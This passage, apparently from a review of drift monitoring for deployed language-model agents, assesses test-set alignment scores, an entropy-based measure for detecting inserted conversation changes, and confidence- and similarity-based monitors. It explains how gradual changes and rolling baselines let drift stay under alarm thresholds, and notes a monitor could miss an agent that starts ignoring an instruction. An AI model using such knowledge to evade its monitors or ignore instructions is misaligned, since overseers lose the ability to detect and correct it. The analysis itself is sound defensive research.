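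The researchers validated the descriptions more thoroughly than the alarm. An older, hand-assembled test set for spreadsheet requests had an alignment of 0.284 with a week of real traffic in April 2026, while a synthetic set built from the descriptions reached 0.917. The agent's average accuracy rating, on a 1–5 scale, was 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the synthetic one, so the old tests probably overstated the agent's accuracy. The researchers also generated queries from the descriptions, classified them again, and used the resulting confusions to improve the categories.

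There is some evidence that the descriptions are linked to quality. In 5,293 rated interactions, seven descriptions helped predict whether users were satisfied, though each added at most 0.015 nats of information. Users gave a negative rating to 93% of the queries that expressed frustration. But these ratings came only from users who chose to give them, so they don't measure how well the agent performs overall. The researchers leave the link between the descriptions and quality measured during operation for future work, along with monitoring the documents the agent reads and writes.

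They also don't report how often the alignment score falls by chance in a normal week, or how soon it responds to a real change. The score can show that a test set no longer represents the users, but its value as an early warning is therefore unproven. An update to the language model that assigns the labels could also look like a change in the users.

### Perfect detection of inserted changes

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, report much stronger results from a cheaper signal. They count the tokens in a conversation and calculate

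P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

Here S is the conversation so far, A is the model's reply and S′ is the next message the model receives. I is mutual information, the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution and the one that would apply if S′ were independent of S and A. P is therefore the fraction of the total entropy that the next message shares with what came before it.

In their experiment, Llama 3.1 8B held long conversations with three other models. After 30 normal turns, the researchers inserted a contradiction, a change of topic or an irrelevant remark, such as a comment about a sandwich, at turns 31, 46, 61, 76 and 91. Each insertion was about 40 words long. P and a related measure detected all of them in all nine trials of each condition.

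Nine insertions is a small sample, and even with all nine detected, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate extends down to 66%. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the conversations, which matters because a monitor that always raised an alarm would also detect every insertion.

The design also makes detection easy because an insertion replaces a whole message after a stable baseline, so the mix of words changes abruptly. If an insertion lowers P by five standard deviations, an alarm set at three standard deviations below the baseline would detect it about 98% of the time. If the same fall is spread over 100 turns, P drops by only 0.05 standard deviations per turn, and its average takes 60 turns to reach the threshold. If the monitor keeps recalculating its baseline from the last 30 turns, the average of P never falls even one standard deviation below that baseline.

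Gradual changes in a real service may also leave the word counts almost unchanged. For example, a reply that promises a refund in 30 days uses nearly the same tokens as one that promises it in five. In the experiment, P correlated significantly with a measure of text similarity in 85% of the conditions, but with a language model's quality ratings in only 44%. This is consistent with a signal that responds mainly to the structure of a conversation.

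A later paper from the same group, *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026), is more cautious. It states that it does not provide a validated detector and did not measure false alarms or detection delay. The paper reports that replacing a message with one from another turn removed 87% to 92% of the measured link between that message and the next. But the link was distinguishable from chance on the model's side in only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a language model.

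### Cheap signals that depend on the setup

An operator can record token counts and stated confidence for every conversation with little overhead. These signals can also reveal large changes. In Saeed and colleagues' experiment, confidence detected almost every complete change of subject. However, changes to the monitoring setup can move the signals just as much.

Kaddour and colleagues changed only the instructions to the model that reviewed the finished code. When they asked it to look for bugs instead of checking whether the solution was correct, GPT's average prediction fell by 11 points for successful solutions and 12 for failed ones. Its calibration error improved from 0.42 to 0.30, but it was no better at distinguishing successes from failures. In a live service, a similar fall could set off a drift alarm even if the tasks had not changed. With Claude, the same instructions lowered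 confidence more for failures than for successes, and the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although the sample was too small to confirm the improvement.

Similarity scores have the same weakness. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents an open-source monitor for coding agents whose providers withhold probabilities. The monitor compares each user request with short descriptions of good working habits and known mistakes. On 100 artificial requests, its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.79 when Wang rewrote these descriptions from general maxims into sentences about specific tasks. The finished monitor reached 0.83 on real coding sessions, with labels from another language model. But it scores only the user's requests, so it could miss an agent that begins to ignore an instruction while the requests look normal.

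An operator can separate some of these causes by rerunning the stored reference tickets after every change to the prompt, the model or the monitor. If confidence on those tickets moves, the setup has changed. If it moves only on live tickets, the cause is more likely to be the customers or the systems the agent uses. The test requires one extra run per stored ticket and a simulated account system, so that the agent doesn't issue the same refunds again.
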